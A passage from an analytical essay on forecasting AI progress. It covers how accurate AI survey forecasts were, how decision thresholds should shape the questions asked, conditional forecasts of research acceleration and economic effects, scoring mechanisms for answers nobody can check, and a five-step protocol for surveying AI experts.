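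The errors also depended on the kind of question:

- **Test scores and mathematics:** mostly too low, with some misses in the other direction in 2025.
- **Revenue:** much too low in 2025, even among people who expected very fast progress.
- **Public concern:** too high. Respondents expected about five times as many Americans to name technology as the top problem as had done so a year earlier, but the share rose by only about half.
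- **Sweeping claims about general intelligence:** too early in the one case that has come due.

A setting could therefore look accurate just because of the questions its organiser chose. AI Digest's forecasters would have looked almost perfect if it had asked only about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, but very inaccurate if it had asked only about revenue and public opinion.

### Are accurate forecasters right about the long run?

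In the XPT, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions about 2025 and their forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold consistently different views on existential risk from the least accurate quarter. These results therefore give organisers no clear basis for using accuracy about 2025 to decide whose views on 2050 or 2100 to adopt.

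This may be partly because 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, especially when most have nothing to do with AI. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only 0.2. The result doesn't rule out a modest link between short-run accuracy and good long-run judgement. Even a clear correlation would only have shown what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

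AI Digest's survey, which was entirely about AI, found something similar. People who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. The benchmark scores therefore support the later dates as well as they support 2030. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, published by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind a well-known scenario of very fast progress, says that, taken naively, the results suggest AI is on track for 2030, because the forecasters' median date was 2030 and they were about right on benchmarks.

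People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about AGI because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of that scenario, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. One of their main disagreements is over how strongly high benchmark scores indicate that AI can do real jobs. Both could forecast a programming score perfectly without settling that disagreement. Forecasts of revenue, hiring or the work companies hand over to AI would come closer to testing it, but forecasters have the least data on these.

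The XPT's next set of questions comes due in 2030. One, which bears directly on the long run, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have been much less wrong, as they were about the Olympiad. If he hasn't, the two groups' Brier scores on the question will differ by only 0.008, which is almost no evidence about which group to believe.

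## Which format should a decision-maker ask for?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI long before anyone can check forecasts about 2050, but they can choose what to ask forecasters. The most quoted question, what year AGI will arrive, is often not very useful, because even a well-calibrated answer may not affect what anyone should do.

### When does a forecast change a decision?

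Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that costs 1 billion dollars and would prevent an AI accident that might otherwise happen by 2030 and cost 10 billion dollars. If the chance of the accident is *p*, doing nothing costs 10*p* billion dollars on average, so the rule is worth adopting if *p* is above 10%. A government that especially fears large losses would adopt it at a lower probability.

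The government would make the same decision at 15% as at 60%, but a different one at 8% than at 12%. Pressure on forecasters therefore does harm here only if it changes the decision. If experts who believe 50% lower their answer to 30%, the government still adopts the rule. If experts who believe 12% lower theirs to 8%, the government does nothing and loses 1.2 units on average instead of 1.

An expert's median date for AGI doesn't show whether they put the chance of AGI by 2030 above or below 10%. Two experts might both give 2050, while one puts that chance at 3% and the other at 15%. If AGI would certainly cause the accident and nothing else could, only the second expert's forecast justifies the rule. If AGI would cause it half the time, the second expert's chance of an accident is 7.5%, and neither forecast justifies the rule.

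The threshold also depends on how much loss the rule prevents. A rule that prevents half of such accidents is worth its cost only if the chance of an accident is above 20%, while one that prevents a loss of 1,000 is worth it above 0.1%. In the XPT, the median chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. Both medians would justify a rule with a threshold of 0.1%, but only the experts' would justify one with a threshold of 10%. Decision-makers should work out their threshold before they commission a forecast.

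Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing forecasts of existential risk that people can act on. They propose judging forecasters on more than accuracy, including how well they predict which questions, explanations and safety measures other forecasters will find valuable.

### What if AI speeds up AI research?

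A conditional forecast can show what evidence should change a decision. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would grow by at least as large a factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, doubling computing power while using algorithms that need half as much of it for the same result increases effective compute fourfold.

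The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked what the chance would be if AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people at the day-long research tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

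If the accident in the example above were a threefold acceleration, the experts would want the rule now and the superforecasters would not, but both would want it once AI had passed the month-long test. They could agree today on a rule that takes effect only if AI passes that test, though the experts would think that too late.

The groups disagreed much more, however, about what faster research would lead to. They forecast four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions, so the large gap between them remained. According to METR, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split on that and doubted that AGI would have such effects.

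Forecasters who would agree if a condition were met can end up disagreeing more than before if it isn't. Suppose the experts give AI a 50% chance of passing the month-long test and the superforecasters give it a 25% chance. To be consistent with their overall forecasts, the experts must put the chance of acceleration without a pass at 19.5%, and the superforecasters must put it at about 4.7%. If AI fails the test, the two groups will therefore disagree more than they did at the start.

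This calculation treats each group's medians as one person's views, which is risky with so few people. METR warns that some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, though four others had a related master's degree or research experience. The pilot is stronger evidence that the method can find a useful trigger than that this particular trigger is the right one.

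### What if AI progress is rapid?

A much larger study applied the same idea to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent about eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, with prizes for the best explanations but not for accuracy. The 121 experts in the final sample were only 2.5% of the 4,866 the organisers contacted.

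Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, whether or not businesses have adopted it.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
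|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The overall forecasts look close to recent growth, which averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects growth somewhat below the 4% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

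A government designing unemployment insurance also needs forecasts of less likely outcomes. If progress is rapid, the median economist sees a 10% chance that at most about 45% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62% now. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about 1.4%, before counting the other scenarios. That is too small to affect the median forecast, but it would justify a policy worth adopting when the chance of such an outcome is at least 1%.

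The conditional forecasts also help show whether economists disagree because they expect different AI or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues split up the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

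The last figure is small because economists expect AI to have modest effects. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%, and the typical economist thinks rapid progress would add roughly one percentage point to growth, so moving from 7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to an overall forecast. By contrast, the middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

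To narrow economists' disagreement, a finance ministry should therefore collect evidence on how businesses adopt AI before paying for more benchmark forecasts. But the scenarios are broad, and two economists who both assume "rapid progress" may have different AI systems in mind, so some of the 16% may really be disagreement about AI.

### The same questions in LEAP

In February 2026 LEAP put a shorter version of the survey to its own panel. An appendix to the economic study compares the two sets of answers:

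| Median economist's forecast | Economic study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55% | 55% |

The forecast probability of rapid progress was twice as high in LEAP as in the other survey, but the conditional forecasts hardly differed. A policy that made sense only if rapid progress were at least 15% likely would be justified by LEAP's forecast but not by the other survey's. A plan for what to do *if* progress is rapid would be much the same with either survey.

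LEAP surveyed different economists, at a later date and with a shorter survey, so the comparison can't show which of these differences raised the probability. The agreement on economic effects may also be partly artificial. Karger and colleagues suspect that their participants relied too heavily on the historical figures shown in the survey, and LEAP's panellists may have done the same. Experts in different fields also disagreed about growth for 2025–2029 if progress is rapid, with LEAP's computer scientists expecting 5% and the economists 3%.

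### A condition is not a cause

A decision-maker who asks for the chance of disaster if a law passes and the chance if it doesn't may not learn the law's effect. Karger and colleagues explain why in their 2021 paper on reciprocal scoring, using the example of mask mandates. Governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster can expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they believe masks save lives.

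An AI licensing law could have the same problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and that the chance of a disaster is 30% if it is and 2% if it isn't. A licensing law would halve either figure. Politicians are 80% likely to pass it if AI is dangerous and 20% likely if it isn't. An honest forecaster would then give an 8% chance of disaster if the law passes and 3.6% if it doesn't, so the law would seem to more than double the risk even though it halves it.

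The remedy is to ask what would happen if the government adopted the law immediately, with everything else unchanged. The same forecaster would then say 3.8% with the law and 7.6% without it. Participants in the economic study were similarly told to judge each of six policies in isolation and to ignore the political conditions that might lead to its adoption.

It also asked separately which policies people supported. Economists thought a federal job guarantee would raise labour force participation more than the other five policies would, but only 14% of them supported it, compared with 57% of the public. They forecast smaller effects from retraining displaced workers, but 72% of them supported it. A minister who asked only "What should we do?" would not have learned that economists and the public disagreed far more about the policies than about the economy.

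### How can you reward honesty when nobody can check the answer?

Proper scoring rules need a known outcome, so they can't be used to pay people in time for forecasts about 2050, or at all for forecasts of what an unpassed law would have done. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways to pay people for such answers by comparing their answers with other people's.

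Before trying any of them, an organiser should check whether the answer is unknowable or just expensive to find out. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty as long as there is some chance that the forecast will be scored. An organiser could therefore ask for forecasts of ten costly safety tests, then run just one, chosen at random after everyone has answered.

#### Reciprocal scoring

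The XPT rewarded people for predicting other people's forecasts on its long-run questions. In the basic version of this method, two groups that can't communicate predict each other's median forecast.

If all forecasters expect the other group to work hard and report honestly, their best guess of that group's median forecast is their own best guess of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the natural point for teams to converge on when they all expect the others to aim for it.

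Forecasters could also converge on other answers, though. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century. They would win the prize if they all said zero, all said 100 million after a quick search, or all said 500 million after serious work. One participant whom the others know to be diligent can rule out the low-effort answers, provided that everyone who does the work expects to reach the same result.

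A prize for matching the other group's forecast gives an expert with unusual evidence a reason to hide it. Suppose an expert believes the chance of an accident is 20% but expects the other group to say 5%. If the expert cares equally about the truth and the prize, and both penalties grow with the square of the error, the best report is halfway between, at 12.5%. If the prize matters three times as much as the truth, the best report falls to 8.75%, below the government's threshold of 10%.

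The experiment in which reciprocal scoring matched a proper scoring rule gives only limited reassurance. Participants under reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when the comparison covered the whole range of forecasts and not just the median. They were also predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, not a group like their own. Lehmann notes that they may have expected such a panel to be close to the truth, which would have made honesty more attractive. AI experts predicting other AI experts would have less reason to expect this. If two groups of AI experts rely on the same misleading benchmark, each will predict the other well and be rewarded for a shared mistake.

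#### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed this method in 2004. Each person chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of the group will choose each one. They earn points for predicting the shares accurately and for choosing an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

For example, 100 experts might be asked whether AI will be able to run a research laboratory by 2035. If they all predict that 20% of the group will say yes, and 30% do, each "yes" earns the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or about 0.41 points, and each "no" earns the natural logarithm of 0.70/0.80, or about −0.13. This scoring rewards honesty because people should treat their own belief as a sign that others share it, and so should expect their true answer to be more common than the group predicts.

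The argument assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs and differs only in the evidence they have seen since, which isn't true of AI experts. The method also needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, and people can sometimes earn as much by coordinating on a false answer as by answering truthfully.

The points can't distinguish insiders from enthusiasts either. The extra "yes" votes might come from laboratory staff who have seen an unreleased model, or from people who share an unfounded belief and know that it is unusual. The scoring also can't reveal a mistake the whole group shares, because it doesn't check answers against the outside world.

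Organisers rarely explain this scoring to participants and usually just tell them that honest answers earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". In one experiment, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%. People who really had to donate gave 44%, and those told that honest answers would earn the most said 47%. But this promise may be false, since honesty earns the most only if other people are honest and the scoring's assumptions hold. Most of these experiments tested whether people would report something they already knew, not whether they could forecast.

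#### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that settles without a verified outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The last forecast replaces the outcome when payments are calculated. Earlier forecasters gain if they moved the probability towards the final forecast and lose if they moved it away. The last few receive a flat fee because they set the final forecast or have too much influence over it.

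If the previous forecast is 20% and yours is 30%, a final forecast of 40% earns you

0.4 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.7/0.8) = 0.08

If the final forecast is 20%, the same move loses 0.03. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's answers, so their forecast should be the best available substitute for the truth. If everyone repeats the starting number, the market pays nothing, which discourages one way of cheating.

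Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, start with the same beliefs and have independent evidence. They do not test the market on people. Independence is the weakest assumption for AI. Suppose five forecasters have all read the same benchmark result, which should double the odds of an event from 1:4 to 1:2, or from 20% to 33%. If each thinks the others have different evidence, each doubles the odds again, and the forecast reaches 89%. In an ordinary market, a trader who noticed the error could profit if the event didn't happen, but in this market that trader profits only if the last forecaster notices it too.

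Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these mechanisms is still too weak to recommend them for science, policy or business. In an early test of a related method, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. Honesty took no effort in that game and cheating was easy, so it was an unusually harsh test of the method. For now, a sensible organiser would pay experts for their time, reward accuracy on questions that will be resolved within a year or two, and use reciprocal scoring only as an extra measure.

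### A five-step protocol

No well-known survey of AI experts was designed by first agreeing the threshold with the decision-maker and then writing questions about the chance of a specific harm by a specific date.

1. **Collect independent private answers.** Everyone forecasts before seeing other people's numbers, and the organiser identifies them only by code. This limits copying and the pressure to please an audience. The Estimize experiment supports blind answers, and the study of stock analysts who became anonymous supports hiding names, but neither involved AI experts. The cost is that readers can't check for conflicts of interest themselves, so the organiser should at least publish results by type of employer.

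2. **Use two wordings.** A random half of the experts might give a percentage while the other half answer "1 in X". If both medians are above the threshold, the wording doesn't affect the decision. Experiments have shown that wording can move answers a long way, but that combining two wordings improves accuracy is only a reasonable guess. Each version also gets half as many people. Organisers can catch some misunderstandings by returning contradictory answers, as Karger and colleagues did in the economic study, where the corrections changed the group results only slightly.

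3. **Exchange reasons without names.** Experts read one another's arguments but not one another's numbers, so that evidence can spread without everyone drifting towards the median. Most studies of Delphi support anonymous feedback. Leaving out the numbers is a change reasoned from Estimize, and nobody has tested it on AI experts. Somebody has to edit the arguments so that they don't identify their authors, and laboratory staff may have to leave out their best evidence.

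4. **Ask for a second private answer.** People can then change their minds without their colleagues knowing. Delphi studies support a second round, but whether privacy makes AI experts more willing to move is untested. A longer process also loses people, as the XPT did. The organiser should compare the two answers of those who finish, because the median can move just because others have left.

5. **Publish the full spread.** The report should include both rounds, both wordings and the share of experts above the threshold. A median of 8% means something different if 45% of experts are above 10% than if 5% are. This guards against summaries that hide alarming answers, like Anthropic's survey option that covered everything below 50%. Whether decision-makers choose better when they see the spread is also untested, and it lets campaigners quote whichever extreme they like.

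Sixty experts working five hours each at $100 an hour would cost $30,000, plus staff time, and the process would probably take a month or two. An organiser with only a week could keep the first, second and fifth steps. If no plausible result would move the decision-maker across the threshold, the survey isn't worth running.

The protocol does little about errors that all the experts share, or about who agrees to take part. Inviting groups that rely on different evidence, and reporting them separately, should help with both problems but won't solve either. Many decisions also need something simpler:

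| Decision | Setting that suits it | What to ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to have staff ready for a model release next month | A busy prediction market | The price, and how much people have traded | Little trading on many AI questions |
| Which abilities to prepare safety tests for next year | Scored forecasts from people who follow AI closely | Ranges for named benchmarks | Past forecasts were mostly too low |
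| Whether to adopt a costly rule now against a rare disaster | The five-step protocol | The chance of disaster by a given date, with and without the rule | Nobody can score the answers in time |
| What event should bring a future rule into force | Conditional forecasts from people who disagree | The chance of harm if a measurable event happens | The event may come too late to act on |
| Which economic policy to choose | A private survey of economists and AI experts | Each policy's effect if adopted at once, with support asked separately | Preferences may still colour the forecasts |
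| Whether a company's model has crossed a safety threshold | Outside evaluators who can interview staff and see internal data | A probability, with reasons | Evaluators need the company's permission |
| Which risks to study next | Interviews, or a panel of named experts | Arguments and examples, not numbers | Speakers may conform or play to the audience |
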